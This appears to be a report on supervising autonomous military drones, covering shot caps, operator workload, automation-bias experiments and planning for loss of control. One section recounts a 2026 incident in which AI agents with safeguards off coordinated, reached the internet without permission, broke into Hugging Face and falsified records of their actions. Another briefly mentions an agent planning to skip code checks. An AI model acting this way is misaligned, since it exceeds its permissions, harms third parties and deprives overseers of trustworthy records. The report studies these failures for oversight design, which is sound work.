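40 × 6 × (2.5 / 60) = 10

With a cap of two shots for the whole formation, the drones fire twice, however long the operators take.

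| Time to stop all forty drones | Average shots without a cap | Most shots with a cap of two |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.7 | 2 |
| 2.5 minutes | 10 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 2 |
| 40 minutes | 160, which is every missile | 2 |

Stopping a whole drone fleet in two and a half minutes would be good performance. An operator who is already watching one drone might correct it in 25 seconds, but before ordering the whole fleet to stop, somebody has to realise that several separate shots have the same cause, and the first wrongful shot may even look like a success.

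The figure of ten is an average that assumes the drones start at different points in their ten-minute cycles. If the fault triggers them all at the same instant, then without a cap they fire forty missiles at once, and a faster stop order cannot prevent that first volley. The cap still limits the number to two, which is the best argument for having one.

The cap must apply to the whole formation, because a limit of two shots per drone would let forty drones fire 80. If each drone fires first and reports afterwards, all forty may fire before any of them receives another's report. Each drone should therefore have to reserve a shot from a shared counter and fire only after the counter confirms the reservation.

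Drones that lose their link can't check a shared counter, so the planner has to divide the cap among them before launch. With a cap of two shots, she can give one each to two of the 40 drones and none to the rest. This keeps the total within the cap, but the two drones that can fire may be at the wrong end of the strait when an attack comes. If she instead gives every drone one shot because any of them might need it, she raises the cap to 40.

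A cap on shots doesn't limit deaths in the same way. Two missiles could hit two ferries, so the limit on target length is still necessary.

### What limits cost

An enemy who knows about the cap can use it up. He can send two cheap uncrewed boats towards a tanker, wait for the drones to sink them, and follow with a real attack that the drones are not allowed to respond to. He can also wait out a time limit. If permission to fire lapses five minutes after the link fails, he can jam the link, hold his boats back for six minutes and then attack.

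Raising the cap would help against a larger raid, but every extra shot is also available to a fault. Let *q* be the chance that a raid during the month needs one more shot than the cap allows, and *B* the harm that the extra shot would then prevent. Let *f* be the chance of a shared fault that would use the shot wrongly, and *H* the harm it would do. Another shot is worth allowing if

q × B > f × H

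Suppose a wrongful shot does as much harm as a successful one prevents. If the chance of such a raid is 1 per cent and the chance of the fault is 5 per cent, the cap should stay where it is. If better testing reduces the chance of the fault to 0.5 per cent, the planner can raise the cap. Both chances are hard to estimate, and the enemy can change the chance of a raid at any time. The comparison is still useful because the planner has to consider the raid and the fault together.

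She can also reduce *B* by keeping other defences nearby. If a crewed warship can deal with the third boat, a third shot from the drones is much less valuable and a low cap is easier to accept. While the link works, an officer can restore the cap after checking what the drones hit. She should not let it reset automatically after each engagement, because the cap would then no longer limit the total number of shots a fault could cause.

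A stricter limit of one kind can also make up for a looser limit of another. If all forty drones lost their links and had the fault, extending the time limit from five minutes to thirty without a cap would raise the average number of wrongful shots from 20 to 120. If two shots were divided among the drones in advance, they could fire at most two under either time limit. A planner worried about an enemy who waits can set a longer time limit if the cap is low. But drones may then act on older orders, and a ferry that was in port when the link failed may be in the channel half an hour later.

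Keeping the limits secret makes them harder to exploit, at least until the enemy has watched a few patrols. But some information has to be public. The 1907 convention required that when mines were no longer under surveillance, states warn ship owners about the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. A navy could similarly announce the patrol area and the radio warning that every boat should obey, while keeping the cap and the timer secret.

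Varying the limits from one drone to another would make the patrol even less predictable, but a naval officer who has to remember forty different expiry times will get some of them wrong. It is safer to change the limits for the whole formation each day and show the current ones on her screen.

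## Organising human supervision of machine teams

While the radio link works, an operator can catch mistakes that the drones' limits would allow, such as an attack on a harmless speedboat, but only if she is watching the right drone at the right moment and has some reason to suspect an error. Her chance of catching a mistake depends largely on how many drones she has to watch.

### Teaming in official documents

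A commander creates a human-machine team by giving people and machines one task and dividing the work between them. Britain's main document on the subject is the Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note meant to guide the design of future forces rather than direct current operations. It is old for this field but still in use, and the ministry's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) lists it as a supporting document.

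The ministry advises against automating everything a machine can do and leaving people with whatever remains, because a force built that way would be cheap but fragile. Its example is a 2005 chess tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters to win, and the former world champion Garry Kasparov credited their better way of working with the machines. The example is weaker now, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds very little. But this may not apply to a drone over a strait, which lacks the fixed rules and complete information available to a chess program.

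Britain's Ministry of Defence wants operators to adjust how much each machine does on its own as the risk changes. An operator might leave six drones to search alone while she steers a seventh around a suspicious boat. In 2025 the ministry was still calling for legal and policy frameworks to support human-machine teaming, so British planners probably have to work out many of the details themselves.

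American plans put some supervisors much closer to the fighting. As of March 2025, the Army intended to field its first mixed platoons of soldiers and robots by 2027 and let the robots make first contact with the enemy, according to The Washington Times (2025). Soldiers who control the robots may have to watch a screen and their own surroundings at the same time. Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027* reports that the Army also wants a common controller for its robots, and quotes Lieutenant General Robert Rasch as saying, "We don't want a robot wandering off the battlefield."

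In the air, the supervisor may be a fighter pilot. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) discusses the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a jet-powered drone that flies with crewed fighters. ExecutiveGov reports that it relies on semi-autonomous software. Seck's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (2026) says the Air Force ultimately wants 1,000 of them. BriefGlance's *Air Force's Drone Wingman Takes Flight with Autonodyne Software* (2026) reports that in a trial on February 13, 2026, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct another type of drone, an MQ-20, through a series of manoeuvres. This account reads like an announcement from the software's maker. A pilot who can direct one drone in a test also may not be able to direct four in combat.

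### How many drones can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can supervise her *fan-out*. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a machine can safely work without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long she needs to check it and give it new instructions:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a patrol drone can search for 12 minutes before an operator must check it, and each check takes 2 minutes (these figures, like the others for the strait, are illustrative). After checking one drone, the operator has 12 minutes before she must return to it, enough time to check six others. Her fan-out, the number of drones she can supervise, is therefore 12/2 + 1 = 7. If all forty drones are in the air together, the navy needs six operators.

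An operator with seven drones has to return to the first as soon as she finishes with the last, so she has no time to consider why, for example, three boats have just changed course. A pilot who supervises drones from her own aircraft has even less time. If flying takes 60 per cent of her attention, she has 5.6 minutes for drones in each 14-minute cycle, which is enough for two.

British trials in 2016 suggest a lower figure than seven. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that operators could cope with up to four or five systems at once, provided that none needed concentrated attention. Operators could sustain watching four video feeds, but one who had to fly an aircraft through difficult terrain while avoiding threats was fully occupied and ignored the other systems, intentionally or not.

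The ministry also cites trials in which one operator effectively controlled a swarm of 80 or more drones that appeared to her as a single object. Treating the swarm as one object works for sending it somewhere, but to check 80 identifications she would still have to look at the drones one by one.

### When several drones need attention at once

The formula assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. If each of an operator's seven drones instead needs attention for 2 minutes in every 14, at random times, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. Giving each operator four drones reduces that to 10 per cent but raises the number of operators from six to ten.

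Drones will often need attention at the same time because one event has affected them all. If a jammer switches off and seven drones reconnect, each with a boat for the operator to judge, she can start on only three in the first five minutes, and the last waits 12 minutes. Judging an approaching boat also takes longer than a routine check and can't wait as long, and both differences reduce the fan-out.

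| Situation | Safe neglect time | Interaction time | Drones per operator | Operators for forty drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 | 6 |
| Busy channel | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 | 14 |
| Armed boats approaching tankers | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 1 | 40 |

A navy is unlikely to keep forty operators ready for one busy hour a month, but six can respond faster if they share the drones. The ministry recommends a flexible pool of machines that many operators can call on. If seven alerts arrive together and six operators share them, the last alert waits 2 minutes, instead of the 12 it would wait if one operator handled all seven. The wait rises to 3 minutes if each operator needs an extra minute to understand a drone she hasn't been watching.

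Sharing the alerts doesn't help if fog comes down and all forty drones raise them at once, because six operators would take 14 minutes to get through them. The operators would do better to lock every launcher with one command and then work through the alerts, but somebody has to have built that command and practised using it beforehand.

Unreliable software reduces the fan-out too. Operators have to work harder when they don't trust a machine. If distrust lengthens each check from 2 minutes to 3, the fan-out on a quiet patrol drops from seven to five. A supplier's claim that one person can supervise a given number of drones is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about how often the drones go wrong.

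### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On March 23 a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not respond to the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and believed they were defending themselves. Ten days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18.

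*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the sequence, and the units' established practice of defaulting to automated settings contributed. Britain's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

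The people supervising the Patriot had little time and little reason to doubt the symbol on the screen, and their training had not focused on false alarms. An operator in the strait would be in a similar position if her only evidence about a boat were the drone's label for it.

The crew of the *Vincennes* trusted their ship's Aegis combat system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The Navy's own investigation made the narrower finding that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending.

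### Experiments on trust in AI advice

The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine they should trust more. Horowitz and Kahn tested for both with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

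After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that more knowledge corrects this. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every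 round right.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's background in AI rather than assigning it, so the curve doesn't show that a short course would make an operator rely on AI too much. The curve is still a good reason to test operators after a short course rather than assume the course helped.

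The 2026 study gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's shape, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates from a statistical model were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, as sensible operators should.

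Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they can't show this. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent when practising against the public's 52 per cent, although the statistical model allowed for that. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, when people had more experience of AI.

The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias didn't make them more willing to accept good advice. But the cadets' figure probably includes many trials in which they were right from the start, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. It is based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds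 with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524).

Neither experiment tested whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no warning. An operator who supervises drones faces that situation for most of her shift, so the cadets' low error rate may make her job look easier than it is. An AI agent is even harder to check, because she can't compare its plan with a diagram of a wing.

AI can also give people more advice than they are used to. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary of the US Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, AI gave battle managers more recommendations than people did, and faster, with comparable accuracy. At the same accuracy, more recommendations mean more wrong ones. If 5 per cent are wrong, a list of 10 contains 0.5 errors on average, and a list of 30 contains 1.5.

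Headquarters may also have fewer people to find those errors. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, an AI targeting system, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If a proper check of one target takes five minutes, an officer can check at most 12 an hour. A commander who requires 40 an hour is accepting, perhaps without realising it, that most won't be properly checked.

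### What to show and when to interrupt

The operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the software she is checking. For each boat, her screen should show the camera picture and the shore radar track beside the drone's label. It should also show a sample of the boats the drone has filtered out as harmless. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that if AI filters information until only one choice looks rational, the result is "the illusion of a human made decision".

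The screen should also state how well testers know the software's performance in the current conditions. An operator should put less trust in a label such as "Hostile, 97 per cent" if the drones are in fog and testers have never flown them in it. When deciding whether to fire, she could enter her own judgement before seeing the label, as participants did in the experiments. This takes a few more seconds, and neither study measured whether it reduces errors, so the navy should try it in exercises first.

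Alerts have to arrive early enough for the operator to act on them. An operator who needs 25 seconds to correct a drone may need another 2 minutes if she has just started checking a different one. A boat doing 40 knots covers almost 3 kilometres in those 145 seconds. The drone should therefore raise the alert when the boat is at least 3 kilometres short of the point where the drone would fire.

Too many alerts are as bad as late ones. If only 2 of the 200 alerts in a shift matter, most operators will learn to dismiss alerts quickly. But the navy can't rely only on recognition software to select what triggers an alert, because a drone will raise no alert if the software misclassifies an attacker as a fishing boat. Simple measurements, such as a boat's distance from a tanker or a drone's distance from the border, should trigger at least some alerts.

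### Who may override

When many operators share the drones, two operators may give the same drone conflicting orders. Each drone should therefore have one named operator at a time, and the screen should show who that operator is. Others can have limited powers. In the British example, a watchkeeper in an operations room can't fly an aircraft but can, with permission, briefly turn its camera towards a target.

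Any operator should be able to lock any launcher, just as anyone on watch can tighten a permission. The *Vincennes* shows why the navy should make it harder to overrule the software in order to attack. If a drone labels a vessel as civilian and an operator wants to attack it, a second officer should have to look at the evidence and agree. This would slow the response to a real attacker that the software had mislabelled, so a commander who expects such attacks might choose a shorter check.

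### Rotating and training operators

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying the work of British radar operators, asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within half an hour.

If each operator alternates half an hour at the screen with half an hour of other work, six screens need 12 people per shift, or 36 for three shifts a day. With everyone working five days in seven, the navy needs about 50 operators to supervise forty drones. Without the half-hour breaks, it needs about 25. If the navy budgets for only one operator per screen on each shift, operators will get no breaks from the screen and will still be tired.

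Very reliable software makes the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The navy can address this without making the drones less accurate by inserting false cases, as airports do when they add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage to test screeners. In the strait, supervisors could occasionally show an operator a recording of a ferry labelled "hostile" and see whether she objects. Separate software would have to keep these cases away from the live drones.

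Operators also need to keep practising the work that drones usually do for them. NATO C2COE, a centre for research on command and control, lists skill loss through automation as a risk of human-machine teaming. An operator who hasn't identified a boat by eye for six months will be poor at noticing when the software misidentifies one.

Their commanders need training too. In February 2026 the US Army ran a three-week pilot course for leaders whose future units are likely to include robots, according to the Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*. The first week ends with an exercise in which students write a plan as a company commander. A similar course for the strait should include a day when the link fails, the operators have too many alerts and the right decision is to stop the patrol.

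### Does the supervisor only absorb blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little real control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. Such an operator can protect a company or an armed force from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers from the force of a crash. On this view, adding a supervisor can do harm by making senior officials feel safe approving a system they would otherwise reject.

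A 2018 accident in Arizona supports her argument. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators criticised Uber for failing to guard against drivers' complacency. The company had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed a job that most people would struggle to do well for long.

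The argument is weaker as a case against supervision itself. Pilots regularly correct automation when they can see what it is doing and can overrule it. In October 2008, faulty data caused a Qantas airliner's flight computers to pitch it sharply downwards twice over the Indian Ocean. More than 100 people were hurt, but the pilots regained control and landed without a death. Cadets in the West Point experiment likewise resisted more than 90 per cent of the AI's wrong advice when they could check the aircraft's shape for themselves.

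Lavender, the Israeli software that assigns people risk scores, shows that commanders may matter more than the officers who check the targets. Kahn and colleagues think the targets reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They think early press reports suggesting that officers had only seconds to check each target were probably wrong. If they are right, stricter limits from commanders would have changed more than giving officers more time at the screen.

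A navy can plant false cases among its drones' proposals to test whether its operators supervise in name only. Suppose the drones propose ten wrongful attacks in a month. An operator who catches nine in ten of the false cases will probably let about one of those attacks through, while one who catches one in ten will probably let through about nine. If most operators do as badly as the second, punishing them won't fix the problem, and the admiral should lock the launchers until she has given the operators fewer drones, better evidence or more time.

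## Preparing for accidents and loss of control during an operation

An admiral's drones may do something nobody intended, even if she has set sensible limits and given her operators time to think. She needs a plan for when this happens, and her crews need to rehearse it before the patrol begins. How often she will use the plan depends partly on whether good practice can prevent serious accidents, which researchers have debated since the 1980s.

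### Can good practice prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts affect one another in ways nobody expects. They are also what Perrow called "tightly coupled", meaning that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can react.

One example Scharre uses to explain the risks of autonomous weapons is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It began with a leaking seal. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety devices had switched on and the operators had reacted, but someone had left a cooling valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light showing that it was closed. The operators took eight minutes to find that valve and more than two hours to find another that had stuck open.

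Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work and rarely have accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. The researchers had expected a steep hierarchy with strict rules and were surprised by how flexibly the crews worked. Even the most junior sailor on a flight deck can halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Researchers in this tradition think organisations stay safe by deferring to experienced people, learning from small failures and letting authority move up or down as the situation requires.

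The forty patrol drones are tightly coupled because they share software and can fire within seconds. On Perrow's view, the admiral should loosen the coupling, for example by arming fewer drones or adding a delay before each shot. If the worst possible accident would still be intolerable, she should leave the missiles ashore. On the high-reliability view, she should drill the crews, thank people who report small errors, and let whoever knows most about the drones take charge in an emergency.

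She can do all of this, and good practice can make accidents much rarer, but at least one may still be likely over many sorties. If a serious accident happens once in 5,000 sorties (an illustrative figure, like the others for the strait), a patrol that flies 14,400 sorties a year has a 94 per cent chance of at least one. Halving the accident rate lowers that chance only to 76 per cent.

The evidence from carriers may also transfer poorly. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the original research studied parts of larger organisations, which did not necessarily represent the whole. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's complex tasks. Deck crews can also practise the same work every day without an enemy trying to disrupt it. They can notice something odd and improvise, which the drones mostly cannot.

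Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late, because they focus on what happens after a military fields its software. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's tracking became less precise the longer its computer ran. After about 100 hours its clock was wrong by a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but had not given it priority because they doubted that crews would run the system that long without restarting it.

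Ding blames poor communication between the soldiers and the contractor. An admiral can't redesign her drones during a patrol, but she can have the supplier's engineers on call and tell them how her crews actually use the system.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented recent loss of control over AI agents happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had switched off some safeguards and was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

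METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face counted some 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

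The company had several chances to stop them earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken over an internal server, and take it offline |
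| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containing them |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the models involved |

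OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the break-in about nine days after the break-in started and 23 days after the June alert. Shutting everything down took another nine days. These dates come mostly from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July 5 outage did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance.

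Perrow could point to the unexpected interaction between agents and an ordinary piece of office infrastructure. A high-reliability researcher could reply that people had seen the warning signs for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

A navy could easily repeat the organisational mistakes, even though the patrol drones could not do what these agents did and nobody would send a weapon on patrol with its safeguards switched off for a test. An officer might see a warning and carry on, or return a system to service before anyone has understood the fault.

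### Warning signs and the authority to act on them

A plan for loss of control should begin with a short list of warning signs, each with a numerical threshold and an action to take. Four days before the Dhahran attack, the Army warned Patriot units that very long running times could cause trouble, but it didn't say how long was too long. A useful entry for the strait would be "if a drone's reported position differs from shore radar by more than 500 metres, lock its launcher". Others might cover a shot that no operator expected, a stop order that takes more than ten seconds to take effect, or two drones that mislabel the same boat.

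The June 27 alert reached people who could have stopped the test, and they decided not to. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Thirty minutes is much too long for the armed drones, which without a cap could fire 120 of their 160 missiles in that time. The watch officer should lock the launchers before investigating the alert, while the drones keep monitoring the strait.

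This is worth the false alarms. If they lock the launchers for ten minutes twice a week, the patrol loses 0.2 per cent of its armed time.

Anyone on watch can already tighten a permission, but the plan should also name one officer on each shift who can ground the whole fleet without calling a meeting. The navy should not punish her if she grounds it for a good reason and turns out to be wrong. Most people who feared punishment would wait for more evidence.

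An officer also needs to hear about small oddities that others have noticed. At OpenAI, one team knew about the messages in May and another dealt with the outage in July. A single log that every shift reads and adds to would help her connect a strange label on Monday with a slow stop order on Thursday.

### Containing the fault

A fallback state that works for one drone can cause trouble when forty drones enter it together. If all forty return to a base that can land one every two minutes, the last waits nearly 80 minutes, and some may run out of fuel. The plan should give groups of drones different instructions. Ten might land first while the others circle over empty water with their launchers locked, and any that run low on fuel come down in a marked area of sea.

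The fallback also shouldn't depend on whatever has just failed. As Scharre recounts, the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami that followed disabled 12 of the generators. If the drones use satellite navigation to return home, false satellite signals could both cause the emergency and defeat the fallback.

Isolation keeps the fault from spreading. For a swarm, Sahoo proposes isolating the drones that no longer respond correctly, either by cutting them out of the network or by confining them to an area, and regrouping the rest. Operators then try to recover the isolated drones, starting with the most dangerous. When operators cut the links between drones, they need to keep open the link that carries stop orders.

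If the drones run identical software, one that responds correctly may just not have met whatever triggers the fault yet. The admiral should keep every copy of that version of the software locked until engineers know more. This requires a list of all the copies, including those on spare drones, in simulators and on loan to an ally. OpenAI was still finding a version of its models nine days after it began containing them. The operators also have to withdraw any labels that the faulty drones have passed on, or the targeting agent ashore may keep using them.

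### Warning friendly forces

A weapon that operators can no longer control can disrupt an operation without firing. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a "mad guard dog". Ships would have to avoid it as they would a minefield, but a drone could travel 17 nautical miles in ten minutes, so a prompt warning can cover a much smaller area than a late one.

The warning should say how many drones are affected, where operators last saw them, what they look like, how far their missiles reach and when their fuel will run out. It should also say whether ships may shoot them down. Under every weapons control status, crews do not fire on aircraft they have identified as friendly, so the plan has to name someone who can lift that protection. The navy should settle this before the patrol, because a ship's captain may have less than a minute to decide.

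People outside the operation also need a way to warn its operators. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. A ferry captain may likewise be the first to know that a drone has fired at something, so ferries and tankers need a radio channel that reaches the watch officer directly. Planning for escalation covers whether and how to tell the neighbouring state.

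### Fighting on without the drones

Grounding the drones leaves the strait's merchant ships exposed unless something else protects them. Six crewed boats, for example, couldn't watch the whole strait, but they could escort tankers through in two convoys a day. Shipping would be slower than if every tanker sailed alone, but safer. The admiral should plan the convoys with the shipping companies in advance, including where the tankers would wait.

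A commander who has no substitute for the drones will be very reluctant to lock the launchers, however bad the warning signs are. Crews should therefore practise working without drones for a day, often enough that ordering them to do so feels routine. The drill also needs reviewing from time to time, because steps can stay in a drill after the reason for them has gone. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain, until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as holding the horses, which the crew no longer had.

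### Preserving records

Investigators need to know what inputs the system received, what it did and how engineers built it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also counts the agent's tool use and written reasoning as evidence. In one test, an agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. For the drones, the navy should save camera footage, radar tracks, software versions, operators' orders and the time each order arrived.

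Crews should copy this material before they restart or update anything, since a restart can erase the memory needed to explain the fault. When the strait is under attack, they may not have time to copy it from forty drones. A workable compromise is to set aside one or two of the drones that misbehaved, without restarting or updating them.

An agent's own log may be false. In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and METR found falsified passages, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A navy can reduce this risk by sending records to a store that the agent can't reach and checking them against independent records, as in testing.

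### Conditions for return to use

After the July 5 outage, OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing within two days. A day later, agents regained internet access by another route. The company had fixed individual flaws before its response leaders understood that agents were cooperating to find new ones.

Before the drones return to armed patrol, engineers should be able to reproduce the fault, explain it, and show in new tests that the repair works. They should also look for the same weakness elsewhere. If a drone attacked a grey ferry, retraining its software on pictures of grey ferries may leave it just as likely to attack a grey trawler.

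The officer who approves the drones' return to service should not be the one under pressure to resume the patrol. OpenAI now plans to specify who may order a pause and who may approve restoration after an incident. The drones in the strait could repeat the stages they went through when they first entered service, starting unarmed.

Sometimes investigators never find the cause. The admiral may still need the drones, and can reasonably use them if the limits on them are tight enough that a repeat would do little harm. Drones that only search and report can probably return to service, but drones that fire without approval should not, because she would have no way of knowing whether the fault was still there.

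### When stopping the drones exposes troops

Twenty-eight people died at Dhahran when a defence didn't work, and a commander who switches one off takes a similar risk. For example, forty marines might be holding an islet in the strait. Explosive boats have attacked them twice this week, and the drones stopped both attacks. This morning a drone fired at a fishing boat for no apparent reason. A warship could take over the defence, but it is an hour away.

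The commander can restrict the drones without turning them off. She can lock the launchers on 38 of the 40 drones, leaving only the two nearest the islet able to fire, and require an operator to approve each shot. She can also send the marines into shelter and warn fishing boats away. The marines would then keep much of their protection.

If approval would take too long to stop an attack, she has to compare the risks over that hour. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that kills eight marines, the expected loss is 0.8 lives. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the two drones, firing on their own, hit a fishing boat and kill its crew of five, the expected loss is 0.1 lives. On these figures, it is safer to leave the two drones on until the warship arrives and then lock them. Her order should therefore lapse after an hour unless she renews it.

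The 2 per cent figure is the weak point, because nobody knows just after an unexplained shot how likely another one is. The two risks would be equal if that chance were 16 per cent, and a fault that has already appeared once could well be that likely to recur.

The law of war also limits how much risk to civilians she may accept to protect the marines. If the morning's shot suggests that the drones can no longer tell fishing boats from attackers, letting them fire on their own would be indiscriminate, however many marines it might save. She is responsible for the marines and will naturally want to keep the drones on, so someone above her should make this decision.

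Crews in danger can also reactivate a system too quickly. After the first of the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. When a false missile track appeared, Scharre writes, an operator switched one battery to "ready" while it was still set to fire automatically, and it launched the missile that killed an American pilot. A system that leaves standby should therefore return to a mode in which a person approves each shot.

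### Control as a graded quantity

Locking a launcher is all-or-nothing. In March 2026, Sahoo proposed scoring control from 0 to 1 as it rises and falls during a mission, and using the score to set how much an AI agent may do on its own.

The score combines six measures, each of which also runs from 0 to 1. They cover how closely the agent's understanding of its orders matches the operator's, how much its behaviour changes after a correction, and how far the two agree about the situation. The others are how much of its allowance for irreversible actions remains, how recently an operator confirmed what it was doing, and what share of the group still responds and follows orders. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

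score = min(m₁, m₂, m₃, m₄, m₅, m₆)

| Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, with more frequent checks |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Hold position and protect itself; a person must authorise each action |
| Below 0.2 | Follow a predefined safe behaviour, such as returning to base |

Software outside the agent enforces these levels, so the agent's own reasoning can't override them. Sahoo calls the allowance for irreversible actions an irreversibility budget. Each action has a score between 0, if the agent can fully undo it, and 1, if it can't undo it at all. When the total reaches the budget, the agent must stop and ask for a new authorisation. This catches a series of small steps that would each look harmless to an operator.

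Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. Each drone has a budget of 5 and the group has a total of 25, so the drones can't all use their full budgets.

| Minute | Event | Score | Lowest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Effect of corrections |
| 23 | An enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones accept it | 0.64 | Agreement about the situation |
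| 28 | The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, and one only partly complies | 0.58 | Agreement about the situation |
| 33 | The commander clears the false information from that drone | 0.71 | Remaining budget |
| 45 | The commander confirms the state of every drone | 0.86 | Not stated |

At minute 28 the drones lose permission to take irreversible actions because the score is the lowest of the six measures. The average at that moment is 0.78, which would have let them keep that permission. Using the lowest measure also makes the score sensitive to an error in any one of them. If each measure has an independent 5 per cent chance of reading too low, at least one will do so about 26 per cent of the time.

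The recovery to 0.86 is hard to explain. At minute 33, 71 per cent of the budget remains. Spent budget doesn't come back by itself, so the score can't rise above 0.71 unless the commander grants more budget. Sahoo allows commanders to do this, but the scenario doesn't mention it.

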